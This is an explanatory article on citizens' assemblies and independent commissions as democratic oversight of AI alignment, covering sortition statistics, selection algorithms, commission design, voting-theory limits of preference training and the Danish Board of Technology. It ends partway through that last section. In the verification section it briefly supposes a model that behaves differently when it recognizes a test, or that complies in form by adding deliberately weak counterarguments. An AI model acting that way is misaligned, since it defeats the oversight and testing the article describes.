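# Citizens' assemblies and independent AI safety commissions as democratic oversight of AI

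## What citizens' assemblies and independent commissions are

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to mirror a population. They hear evidence on a public question, deliberate and make recommendations. An independent commission is a public body with its own legal duties, whose members cannot easily be directed or dismissed by the politicians in office. Both have long been used outside technology, and both now appear in proposals for public oversight of artificial intelligence.

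A citizens' assembly gets its authority to speak for the public from resembling it. Its members include women and men, young and old, and urban and rural residents in roughly the same proportions as the population, and most start out knowing no more about the subject than their neighbours do. An independent commission gets its authority from the legislature that delegated a task to it, so companies must obey its lawful orders even if all its members are engineers and lawyers. Critics therefore tend to ask whether an assembly was really representative, and who elected a commission.

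Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend it to have, though this definition doesn't specify which people. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. A model constitution is a written set of principles that a company uses to train its model's behaviour, and no legislature has to ratify it.

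### How an assembly works

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, had counted 733 assemblies and similar processes by October 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. DemocracyNext is a non-profit that promotes assemblies, so its guide describes good practice, which is not always common practice, but the sequence of steps varies little between assemblies.

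A citizens' assembly starts with a mandate, which states what the convening authority asks the assembly to do and what the authority promises to do with the result. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* recommends a neutral question in plain language and a public commitment to respond to the recommendations or act on them. An organization at arm's length from the authority should run the process, so that a minister who wants a particular answer does not choose the speakers.

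The organizers then send invitations to a random sample of between 2,000 and 30,000 people, ideally from a full population register, since voter rolls miss too many residents. A president, minister or council leader signs the letter. A second lottery picks the members from those who volunteer, so that they match the population in gender, age, region and some marker of social position such as education. This second step is called stratified selection, while sortition is the general term for choosing the members of a body by lot. Members usually receive pay for their time. Local assemblies tend to have 25 to 40 members and national ones 100 or more. Assemblies meet for at least four full days, and many national ones meet for 15 to 25. Costs range from US$47,500 for a small Brazilian assembly to several million euros for a national one in France.

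Before the meetings, a group of specialists with differing views prepares an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and a list of experts and advocates, who each get equal time to speak. Members can ask for more speakers. An assembly is probably easiest to steer at this stage, so the guide recommends that organizers publish all the material and that an outside group monitor the process.

Members then work through the evidence in small groups, where trained facilitators make sure everyone speaks, and report back to the full assembly. They draft recommendations and revise them several times, often showing a draft to the authority to check that it is clear, but the members decide the final text. According to DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, a recommendation needs the support of 75 to 80% of members to enter the final report. In an assembly of 40, the lower threshold is 30 votes, so eleven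 members can block a proposal. The members deliver their report to the authority in person, and the authority replies. Uptake, the extent to which recommendations become law, policy or practice, depends on what the authority does next, and an assembly ordinarily has no power to compel it to act.

Citizens' assemblies superficially resemble several more familiar exercises. An opinion poll asks a thousand or more people individually for their current views, without requiring them to learn about the issue or meet each other. A referendum is open to every voter and can bind a government, but voters can only accept or reject a text that somebody else wrote. A stakeholder meeting brings together companies, unions and campaign groups, who speak for their own members and usually arrive with a position. The most similar exercise is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample also studies and discusses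 an issue, but participants choose among options the organizers set beforehand instead of writing recommendations together. Researchers use the term "mini-public" for citizens' assemblies and similar forums, including small citizens' juries, consensus conferences and deliberative polls.

### What 40 seats can represent

*The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that the median process in the OECD's database has 40 participants. Suppose for now that a plain lottery fills an assembly of that size and that everyone selected accepts.

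If a minority makes up 12% of the population, each seat filled by lottery has a 0.88 probability of going to someone outside the group. The probability that all 40 seats do is 0.88^40, or about 0.6%. The group is much more likely to be underrepresented than excluded entirely. Its proportional share is about five seats, but in roughly one lottery out of eight it gets two or fewer.

Opinions are harder to represent accurately. If the public splits 50–50 on a proposal, the margin of error for a 40-member assembly at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 15 percentage points. The share of members who favour the proposal on the first morning could easily be anywhere between 35% and 65%. Spada and Peixoto give the example of a policy that 60% of the public supports. A sample of 40 will normally show support between 45% and 75%, with about a 7% chance that fewer than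 half the members support it. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of members, so reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 400 people.

Stratified selection keeps the minority from being left out by reserving four to six seats for the group and running the lottery within that limit. It does very little to make the panel's opinions match the population's, because people of the same age, sex and region disagree with one another. Suppose that 60% of the younger half of the population and 40% of the older half favour the proposal, and that the organizers reserve 20 seats for each half. The margin of error falls only from 15.5 points to 15.2. A trait that predicted opinion closely would help more, and some organizers do use political views as a criterion. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives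 the example of a 100-seat panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. But views on a new technical question may not follow party lines, and every added criterion makes a valid panel harder to find. Quotas on single traits also don't guarantee seats for every combination of traits. Four traits with five categories each, plus gender with two, already make 5^4 × 2 = 1,250 combinations.

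Defenders of assemblies answer that the purpose is to find out what ordinary people conclude after studying a question, not to conduct a small poll. Spada and Peixoto accept this distinction but argue that it makes a single assembly a single trial. Another 40 people, with a different persuasive speaker among them, might have reached a different conclusion, and the only way to know is to run several assemblies in parallel and compare the results. The statistical argument is hard to fault, though juries and parliamentary committees don't meet this standard either. Spada and Peixoto still want to keep assemblies, but would justify them on the grounds that they include people whom existing institutions leave out and protect against organized minorities.

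### Who says yes

The example has so far assumed that everyone accepts the invitation. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports, based on information from organizers, that between 2 and 5% typically do. The median in the OECD's incomplete data is 4%. At that median rate, 10,000 letters produce about 400 volunteers. If the public splits evenly over strict rules for AI, and supporters of strict rules are twice as likely to volunteer as opponents, supporters will make up two-thirds of the volunteers and, on average, two-thirds of the assembly, whatever its size. Quotas for age and gender don't correct this imbalance if it exists within every age group and both sexes.

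The size of such tilts is mostly unknown, because organizers learn little about people who never reply. Spada and Peixoto collect reasons for not taking part from earlier research, including clashing schedules, dislike of public meetings, alienation from politics and a belief that the assembly will change nothing. People with either of the last two reasons could also hold distinctive views about government. Where researchers can measure who takes part, the gaps follow class. *Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* reports a representation index of 1 for women and 0.5 or 0.6 for working-class members in three national assemblies, including the French climate convention, although all three used stratified selection on six criteria. Some of the balance is then lost between selection and the first meeting. In data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies,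 Assos and colleagues found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities and those with the least schooling dropped out at higher rates, which is why many organizers keep alternates.

The public seems to care how representative a mini-public is. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a survey experiment with 1,308 people in which involving a mini-public could make a decision process look considerably more legitimate. Small biases in the mini-public's composition cut that gain substantially, and larger ones could remove it.

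### Quotas against equal chances

A skewed pool also brings two aims of sortition into conflict, because an assembly that mirrors the population can't give every volunteer an equal chance of selection. Suppose 240 of the 400 volunteers are university graduates, while graduates are 30% of the population. The quota gives graduates 12 of the 40 seats, so each graduate has a 5% chance of selection. The other 160 volunteers share 28 seats, so each has a 17.5% chance. With six or seven criteria, nobody can work out these chances by hand, so organizers use software to run the draw.

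Older selection programs added members one at a time and avoided people who seemed likely to break a quota later. They found valid panels but did not control each person's chance of being chosen. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) examined ten real cases in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*. In one, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but the older program gave some volunteers a chance of 0.03% or less. Their replacement, Leximin, first builds a collection of panels that all satisfy the quotas. It then assigns each panel a probability so that the lowest chance any volunteer has is as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, and draws one panel using those probabilities. In the same case, Leximin raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

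According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), Leximin is open to manipulation because it does not limit high selection probabilities. Volunteers with scarce traits can have very good odds, which rewards people who lie about themselves on the form. Minimax, a rule that keeps the highest chances down, often leaves many volunteers with no chance. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) instead give every valid panel the same probability. This is equivalent to drawing 40 names at random, checking the quotas, and redrawing until a panel meets them. Repeated drawing would take far too long, but their faster method worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Individual chances are less equal than under Leximin, but panels tend to have more varied combinations of traits.

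All of these methods select from the people who agreed to take part. In 2020, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues proposed a method that tries to correct for differences in who volunteers. It uses survey data to estimate how likely each kind of person was to volunteer, then weights the lottery inversely, so a volunteer from a group that accepts half as often gets about twice the chance of selection. This can correct for traits that surveys record, such as education, but not for unrecorded ones, such as distrust of government.

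### How a commission is built

Unlike a citizens' assembly, an independent commission is not expected to be a sample of the public, so it does not need the same selection process. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes such bodies as specialized agencies with considerable public authority that elected politicians do not directly control. Its examples include the US Food and Drug Administration and Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. The difficulties lie in drafting the law that creates a commission, which has to settle several points, most of which affect how well the members can resist pressure.

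**Appointment and terms.** A single minister can appoint every member, or the law can divide the choice among a government, a parliament and outside bodies. OECD's *The governance of sector regulators*, which uses 2018 data on 163 regulators in 47 countries, found that one government body makes the appointments in most cases. Long terms help members stay in office longer than the politicians who chose them. Renewable terms tend to weaken members' independence, because a member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

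**Removal.** Many laws let a government dismiss members only on stated grounds such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026 that Congress may not shield members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, from dismissal by the president. The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's distinct history. The ruling on the Federal Trade Commission would very likely apply to a new federal AI commission that wrote binding rules or took companies to court. It might not apply to one that only gave advice, since the Court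 left room to protect members of bodies that exercise no executive power. Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts, which makes it harder for one party to control the commission but also harder for the commission to act quickly. The ruling concerns the federal executive, and a state commission of the kind proposed in California raises separate questions.

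**Funding.** An annual budget gives the government a chance to put pressure on a commission every year, and most of the regulators in the OECD's survey have annual budgets. Budgets that run for several years reduce that pressure. Fees from the regulated companies can reduce it further, but they make the commission's income depend on the industry it oversees.

A developer knows far more about its own models than any outsider. The law can let a commission demand documents, question staff and test models before release, or it can leave the commission to rely on what companies publish or choose to hand over. Without some legal right to information, a commission's other powers are of little use because it will not know when to use them.

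The weakest power a commission can have is to advise. It may also set voluntary or binding standards. It may license auditors, deciding which private or non-profit organizations are qualified to do the testing. Proposals for AI often call these auditors independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The strongest power is to block a release, as the Food and Drug Administration can with a new medicine.

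A company that loses before a commission usually wants to appeal to a court. Legislators can let the judge decide the whole case again, or only check that the commission followed its procedures and had reasons for its decision. They must also decide whether the commission's order applies during the appeal. Keeping a model off the market is expensive for the company if the order was mistaken, but if the company releases the model, a correct order may come too late.

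Legal independence does not guarantee independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti compare the two for 16 European regulators and find only a weak positive relationship that is not statistically significant. Germany's financial regulator scored as more independent in practice than its statute suggested, and the Dutch telecommunications regulator scored as less independent. The sample is small, but the result fits the older worry about regulatory capture.

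Capture happens when an oversight body comes to serve those it oversees. It can happen without bribes, because the regulated companies have more at stake than any member of the public and turn up at every hearing. They also employ most of the people who understand the field, so officials move between the regulator and the industry, and the two come to see problems the same way. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 partly to correct abuses by the railroads, is a textbook case. From 1935 it also licensed interstate trucking companies, and for decades it used that power to keep new firms out and prices up, which benefited the companies that already held licences. Congress opened the trade to new firms in 1980. The OECD found that many countries make departing regulators wait before they take a job in the industry. In a field as small as frontier AI, such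 a rule may put off the few people who are qualified to serve.

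## Why aligning AI raises a question of democratic legitimacy

Some people want a chatbot to write a persuasive political essay for any side that asks. Others want it to refuse, or to add the opposing arguments. The developer has to train the model to do something, and many people will think it should have done something else. The argument that such decisions need democratic legitimacy has five steps:

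1. Aligning an AI system requires a choice among values on which people reasonably disagree, and no technical method makes that choice for them.
2. Whoever makes the choice exercises power over many other people.
3. Power of this kind needs a procedure that the people subject to it have reason to accept.
4. Company decisions and consumer choice do not supply such a procedure.
5. Citizens' assemblies or accountable commissions can.

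Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University who writes about AI and public authority, defends most of this argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). Every step has serious opponents, and the last is the hardest to defend as stated.

### Can training settle the values?

The standard way to train a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict those picks, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. An engineer could say that nobody in this process imposes values, because the developer only measures what people prefer.

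When the raters agree, that is roughly right. When they disagree, the method has to combine their judgments into one score, which it can do in more than one way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on this problem. The usual reward model assumes that a rater prefers answer y to answer z with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fitted model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

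Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X > Y > Z, and 40% rank them Y > Z > X. X wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore puts Y first, although 60% of the raters like X best. Without Z, X would have come first by 60 to 40, and Z may just be a clumsier paraphrase of Y that happened to be in the sample. Many developers replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Training then follows Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the answer the model learns to prefer from Y to X.

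Later training can widen a small difference in raters' preferences. If 52.5% of raters prefer one answer to another, the answers' scores differ by about 0.1. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for how an ideally trained model would then respond. If the two answers started out equally likely, the odds of the more popular one over the other become e^(0.1β), where β sets how strongly training favors high scores. With β = 20, the model gives the slightly more popular answer 88% of the time.

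Personalization avoids choosing one set of values for everyone by letting each user choose the model's values, which works for tone and perhaps for political essays. It doesn't work when the user's choice would harm someone else, as when a user wants help with stalking a former partner. Someone then has to decide where the user's choice ends. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists several possible standards for that decision, including average opinion, expert advice, basic rights and the protection of those most at risk. It argues that training on raters' approval aligns a model with that procedure and not necessarily with justice.

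### Why averaging preferences is not enough

Suppose the developer stops using paid raters and asks the whole public to rank three policies for political essays. Under policy A, the model refuses to write them. Under B, it writes them and adds the main opposing arguments. Under C, it writes whatever the user asks for. A third of the public ranks the policies A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the last third C > A > B. Someone could reasonably choose the last ranking because they think refusing is at least honest, while adding unrequested opposing arguments is insulting.

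If two-thirds of the public prefer policy A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, then whichever policy the developer adopts, a two-thirds majority would prefer a particular other one. Averaging the results doesn't help, because each policy wins half of its comparisons and all three tie. Voting on two policies and then putting the winner against the third does produce a final winner, but whoever sets the order determines which. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, and A wins if it is between B and C.

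The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that can turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and he set two further conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must too. The collective order of two options must also depend only on how people rank those two, so that adding a third option cannot reverse it. The only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences the collective ranking follows regardless of what everyone else prefers.

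Designers who combine people's rankings must therefore give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, whatever formula they use, and choosing which one is a question of fairness. Asking people for scores instead of rankings avoids the theorem, but then someone must decide whether one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's.

Several recent papers extend these results to language models. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences among answers if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that, with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes each rater's ranking is drawn from a random process in which every ranking is possible,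 and real opinions may be more orderly. Even if there is a cycle among thousands of possible answers, it may not involve any that people care about.

Ordinary training can even override a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) builds on an earlier proof about reward models that score an answer as a weighted sum of its features. After standard training, such a model can give the higher score to the answer that every rater likes less. This is partly because a weighted sum can't represent some preferences. If length is the only feature, it can rank the shortest or the longest answer first, but never the medium one, even if everybody likes that best. The paper proposes a method that penalizes these violations. On a dataset that records each rater's choices, it produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences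 than the usual method. The method helps, but no ranking can respect all of the majority's preferences when they form a cycle.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cautions against applying voting theorems to AI too directly. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a model's answers change during training, and the developer may collect feedback strategically.

### Can deliberation remove the cycle?

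Members of a citizens' assembly don't just hand in rankings. They talk first, and there is some evidence that talking makes cycles rarer.

Policies A, B and C run from the most restrictive to the least. A person's ranking is single-peaked along that line if, on each side of her favourite, she likes options less the further away they are. A > B > C and B > C > A are single-peaked, but C > A > B is not, because it puts the middle option last. Suppose discussion leads the third group to judge the policies by how restrictive they are, so that its ranking becomes C > B > A. B now beats both A and C by two to one, which removes the cycle without changing any group's favourite. Duncan Black proved in the 1940s that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked rankings along the same line, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

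*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect in nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Participants ranked three to five options before and after a weekend of discussion. For each issue, the researchers calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. In the example of the political essays, that share rises from two-thirds before the discussion to 100% afterwards.

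The share rose by an average of 0.10 across the thirteen issues. It rose by 0.13 on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention and did not rise on the three prominent ones. In the polls that tested knowledge, it rose by 0.15 among the participants who knew most at the end and by 0.05 among the others, so learning probably contributed to the increase. Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues, so the rise did not come from people converging on the same answer.

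This evidence comes from real people considering real policy questions, which makes it better than most in this area, but none of the questions concerned AI. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) found an exception in computer simulations. When the simulated participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. If both results carry over to AI, an assembly would help most on a question that is not yet a familiar public dispute.

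### Power, permission and the market

Abiri argues that AI systems already do some of what governments do. They rank speech, filter job applicants and sort claims for benefits, so they help determine what people can know and what options they have. An applicant whom a model screens out never agreed to its rules. The argument is convincing for some systems but weaker for others. Deciding how often a chatbot apologizes is not obviously an exercise of power over anyone, just as nobody demands a vote on how cars handle. Abiri accepts this and would require public rule-making only for systems with a real effect on speech, access to opportunities, or legal and administrative decisions.

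Someone who accepts all this may still think that getting the values right matters more than who chooses them. *Position* (2026) argues that AI should follow human aspirations instead of human flaws, and notes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. A fair procedure can therefore produce a bad rule. The paper adds that explicit principles are easier to contest than the preferences of the raters a company could afford to hire. Both observations count against leaving everything to a majority vote, but they don't settle who should write the principles. People who disagree about values will also disagree about whether the principles are good, and those who lose the argument need some reason to comply other than the winners' confidence. The constitutional rights and courts that democracies use to guard against bad majorities are also procedures.

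Abiri has a more practical reason to care about procedure. Social media companies let far more people publish and organize, yet the public still questioned their right to set the rules. People could react the same way to a perfectly benevolent AI. Abiri uses "legitimacy" here to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful. A stricter definition requires that people have good reason to accept that power. Abiri also cites research in China in which respondents saw government policies as more legitimate merely because they took the form of law, even when the policy was online censorship. People can evidently believe an institution is legitimate without good reason, so the case for public oversight needs the stricter definition.

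The market gives people a different kind of say. Several companies sell frontier models with different rules, and users who dislike one model's rules can switch to another, so the companies have a real incentive to find out what users want. But users choose a model for its price and ability as well as its values, and may accept values they dislike to get the other two. Large customers also have more influence than small ones, and people affected by a model they don't buy, such as a rejected job applicant, can't influence the company by switching.

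A company can instead improve its own procedures. Meta, for example, set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. Abiri thinks that such boards can make a company's rulings less arbitrary but cannot justify its having that power in the first place. Some developers have consulted the public, but a company still makes the decision itself if it is free to ignore the results. In one experiment, Anthropic let people propose and vote on principles for a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully incorporated the results of its public deliberations into its models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also finds little evidence that developers have adopted such methods.

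### Why not leave it to parliament?

An elected legislature has a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than any citizens' assembly or commission, because every adult citizen can help choose and remove it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) builds on that claim by proposing law as a source of the rules and principles that guide AI systems, since legislatures and courts have long experience of weighing competing values in public. A new body might then duplicate the work of an institution that already has authority, or help politicians avoid that work.

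But legislation leaves most of a model's behaviour open. A statute is unlikely to say whether a chatbot should add opposing arguments to a political essay, and where the constitution protects free speech, the legislature may not be allowed to regulate this. Statutes also change slowly, while developers release new models every few months. In other fields, legislatures delegate such details to regulators. The last step of the argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Assemblies and commissions cannot replace the legislature, and a commission has no legal powers without it. But both can do work that legislators lack the time or expertise to do, on terms that legislators set and can change.

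*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) presents the most ambitious version of this idea. Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution. Abiri credits this method with letting people read and debate a model's general principles, but argues that the reasons behind a particular output stay obscure and that the principles come from a company instead of a political community. Under Abiri's proposal, the public would draft the constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultation, and developers would have to use it in training every frontier model that operates in the jurisdiction. Special courts for AI and a compliance system would support the constitution.

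The later article, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, allows more flexibility in form but sets more specific conditions. It argues that the public should make the rules through institutions it already regards as authoritative, such as legislatures, agencies or supervised industry bodies. People should be able to find the rules, read them in plain language and see what has changed. Anyone adversely affected by a decision should get a prompt, impartial review. Mini-publics can help draft the rules if they are credibly representative and work publicly, and if the institution that receives their proposals must either adopt them or explain why not. Abiri warns that without these conditions the process becomes ceremonial.

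A single constitution for every model also carries a risk that these conditions reduce but don't remove. Whoever gained control of the public drafting process could influence what all the models in a country say, whereas competing companies at least write different rules. For political speech in particular, it may be wiser for a public constitution to set a few outer limits than to prescribe good answers.

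Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, approach public control through the mathematics of voting. They describe an AI system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a request, each P is what one affected person or group wants from the system, and Y is the output. Most current systems ignore the Ps. If a system does take them as inputs, it can be tested against standard conditions from voting theory. For example, a person who states a preference should never get an output she likes less than the one she would have got by staying silent. No real system will pass every time, so they suggest running many requests and counting the failures. They prove no new theorems and test no actual system, but an auditor could use their approach to measure how responsive a system is to the public.

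The paper also identifies decisions that the public could share throughout development, from whether to build a system at all to what training data to use and when to release it. It treats the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are principles. Suppose 60% of people approve one set of ten principles, 40% approve a different ten, and the constitution has room for only ten. Choosing the ten most popular would include only the majority's principles, while a proportional rule would include six of the majority's and four of the minority's. The proportional rule seems fairer, but unlike a parliament, which can keep debating its disagreements, a model has to act on one principle when its principles conflict, and somebody must decide which. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who counts as affected and how to find out what non-experts want on technical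 questions.

### Input, process and result

People can have reason to accept a decision because of who had a say in it, how the deciding body reached it, or how well it works. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Citizens' assemblies and AI safety commissions have different strengths on each.

An assembly can claim input legitimacy on the grounds that its members resemble the public and that everyone, in principle, had a chance of a seat. This claim is weaker because few people accept the invitation, and the public cannot vote members out. A commission's input legitimacy is indirect because voters choose legislators, who create the commission and usually help choose its members. Long terms and protection from dismissal make a commission more independent, but they also weaken its link to voters and so reduce its input legitimacy.

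The quality of an assembly's process depends on balanced evidence, enough time and a public record of its reasons. Outsiders can read that record but have no right to challenge the recommendations. Commissions usually have to hear the companies they regulate and give written reasons, and the companies can appeal to a court. These rules suit decisions about a particular model better than an assembly's procedure, but companies can afford to use such rights far more often than citizens can.

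A commission stands to gain or lose the most legitimacy through its results. If it has the legal power to inspect a model and delay its release, it can prevent harm directly, and the public may well accept it for that reason even if few people could name a member. A commission captured by the industry it oversees loses this justification, because it has neither a popular mandate nor good results. An assembly gives advice, so its results depend on whether that advice is adopted and whether ordinary citizens can judge technical evidence well.

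### The dispute over blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks a political system would become less democratic if the government promised to enact an assembly's recommendations. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) examines two reasons for giving mini-publics the power to decide. One is that deliberation acts as a filter that improves people's judgment. The other is that the members mirror the population.

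She argues that the two reasons don't support each other. If the aim is good judgment, the panel doesn't need to mirror the public, since a panel of experts, or one that included well-informed foreigners, might judge better. And if the public's unfiltered opinion deserves so little weight, it is hard to explain why the public should vote in elections. But if the panel is supposed to resemble the public, the filter is a problem, because members often change their minds as they learn and may no longer think like the people they were meant to mirror.

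Everyone outside the assembly would then have to accept its decision on trust. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls this blind deference, meaning that a person defers with no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made had she thought about the question with the relevant information. Someone who learns that an assembly voted 30 to 10 for policy B doesn't know which side she would have ended up on. Lafont doesn't object to delegation as such, because a voter who picks a representative for their shared values and aims has a reason to expect agreement, even on subjects she knows nothing about. Lafont would keep mini-publics but use them to inform and stimulate debate among all citizens, who would still have to be persuaded.

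Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, takes nearly the opposite view in her book *Open Democracy* (2020). She would let bodies chosen by lottery make law, and has since extended the idea to global questions, including AI. She argues that elections are not the most democratic way to choose representatives, because they favour people with money, connections and confidence. In her account, a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power, and with regular rotation many people govern at some point in their lives. She also argues that a diverse group of ordinary people can solve problems better than a more uniform group of able people. Citizens outside the assemblies could put proposals to them and call referendums.

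Voters also defer to elected politicians, often with little idea how those politicians will vote on bills written after the election. Lafont answers that a politician's party and programme still give voters some reason to expect agreement. Her critics have asked exactly when deference counts as blind. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge suggested that it is not blind if citizens authorized the body they defer to and can withdraw its powers. Lafont replies that people who hand all decisions to a dictator don't live in a democracy merely because they may dismiss him later. The theorist Robert Goodin described a citizen who accepts majority rule because, under certain conditions, it maximizes how often she gets her way. Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly.

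That concession helps Landemore's side. If an assembly mirrors the population, a citizen who doesn't know what she would conclude has a better than even chance of agreeing with its majority, which gives her some reason to expect agreement. That reason is weak when the assembly has 40 members drawn from the few per cent of people who accepted the invitation, and it doesn't apply to someone who already knows that her values are unusual. The case for giving an assembly binding power over AI therefore depends on representative sampling, which organizers rarely achieve. Advisory assemblies mostly avoid the objection, because elected politicians still decide and everyone else can still argue with them.

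Lafont's definition also helps in judging commissions. Few citizens could evaluate a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. But they aren't deferring blindly to a commission that can if they have reason to think it would decide as they would with the same knowledge. Almost everyone has such a reason if the law requires the commission to prevent mass casualties, but they have much less reason if the law requires it to make AI beneficial, because people disagree about what is beneficial.

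### What a public rule needs from engineers

A democratically chosen rule has no effect on a model's behavior if developers cannot train the model to follow it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, separates the normative task of choosing values from the technical task of getting a system to act on them. It quotes an earlier author's warning that there is no point in aligning AI systems with principles "they cannot be aligned with". Abiri acknowledges this problem and calls public constitutional AI a thought experiment that assumes training on a constitution does what its developers say it does.

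This is a large assumption. Suppose the public adopts policy B, under which the model writes political essays and adds the main opposing arguments. The developer has to turn that policy into training material, and the model has to generalize from it. The model might comply in English but not in Tamil, or add opposing arguments so weak that they strengthen the essay's case. Halpern and colleagues note that feedback covers only a small sample of requests, answers and people, and that a model trained with a reward model that has all the right properties may still lack them.

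Outsiders must also be able to check the result. If a tester tries 1,000 requests and finds no violation, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A service that handles 100 million such requests a day could then fail up to 300,000 times. This estimate assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way when it appears to recognize a test. Each new version needs testing again. Companies can withhold training data, hidden instructions and a model's internal workings as trade secrets, so testers often need a legal right of access. A commission can have this right, but an assembly normally cannot.

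The wording of a rule affects how well anyone can check whether a developer follows it. An assembly may find it easiest to agree on a principle such as respect for human dignity, but a developer could use that principle to defend almost any answer to a political question, and the company would again be choosing the values. To prevent that, the public has to write rules specific enough to test, or give a public body the authority to interpret the vague ones.

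## The Danish Board of Technology and its citizen panels

From 1986 to 2012, the Danish Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) was a public body that advised parliament on technology and brought in ordinary citizens to question experts. It combined some features of an independent commission with an early kind of mini-public, the consensus conference, in which about 15 lay people examine a technology and write a joint report. Organizers in many other countries copied the format. Every party in the Danish parliament eventually agreed to end the Board's funding.

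### Its own agenda, but an annual grant

The Danish parliament, Folketinget, created the Board in 1986 as a temporary body and replaced it with a permanent one in 1995, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. EPTA is a network of European bodies that do technology assessment (TA) for parliaments, studying how a technology may affect people, society and the environment. The bill that abolished the Board, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), reprints the 1995 Act in full.

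The Act required the Board to follow new technology, assess it independently and pass the results to politicians and the public to encourage popular debate. The Board also had to favour methods that involve individual citizens directly. A minister appointed the chair and ten members for three-year terms, renewable once. The minister chose the chair and three members freely, while unions, employers, local governments, research councils and other organizations put forward the other seven. Members of parliament could not serve. Parliament and the government could suggest topics, but the Board set its own programme.

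This arrangement made the Board fairly independent compared with the regulators in the OECD's survey, where a single government body usually makes the appointments. Unlike a regulator, the Board could only advise, and the Act gave it no right to demand information from companies. Parliament set its grant every year in the national budget, and in 2011 the grant was 10.5 million kroner, or about €1.4 million.

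### Fifteen citizens question the experts

The Board adapted the consensus conference from a 1977 American procedure in which experts met to assess medical technologies. Hendriks (2005) explains in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* that the Danish version put lay citizens at the centre instead. According to Lars Klüver, who managed the first conference and later became the Board's director, the idea came up over beers one Friday and still seemed good after the weekend (Visscher, 2012, *How to involve ordinary citizens in complex political decisions*).

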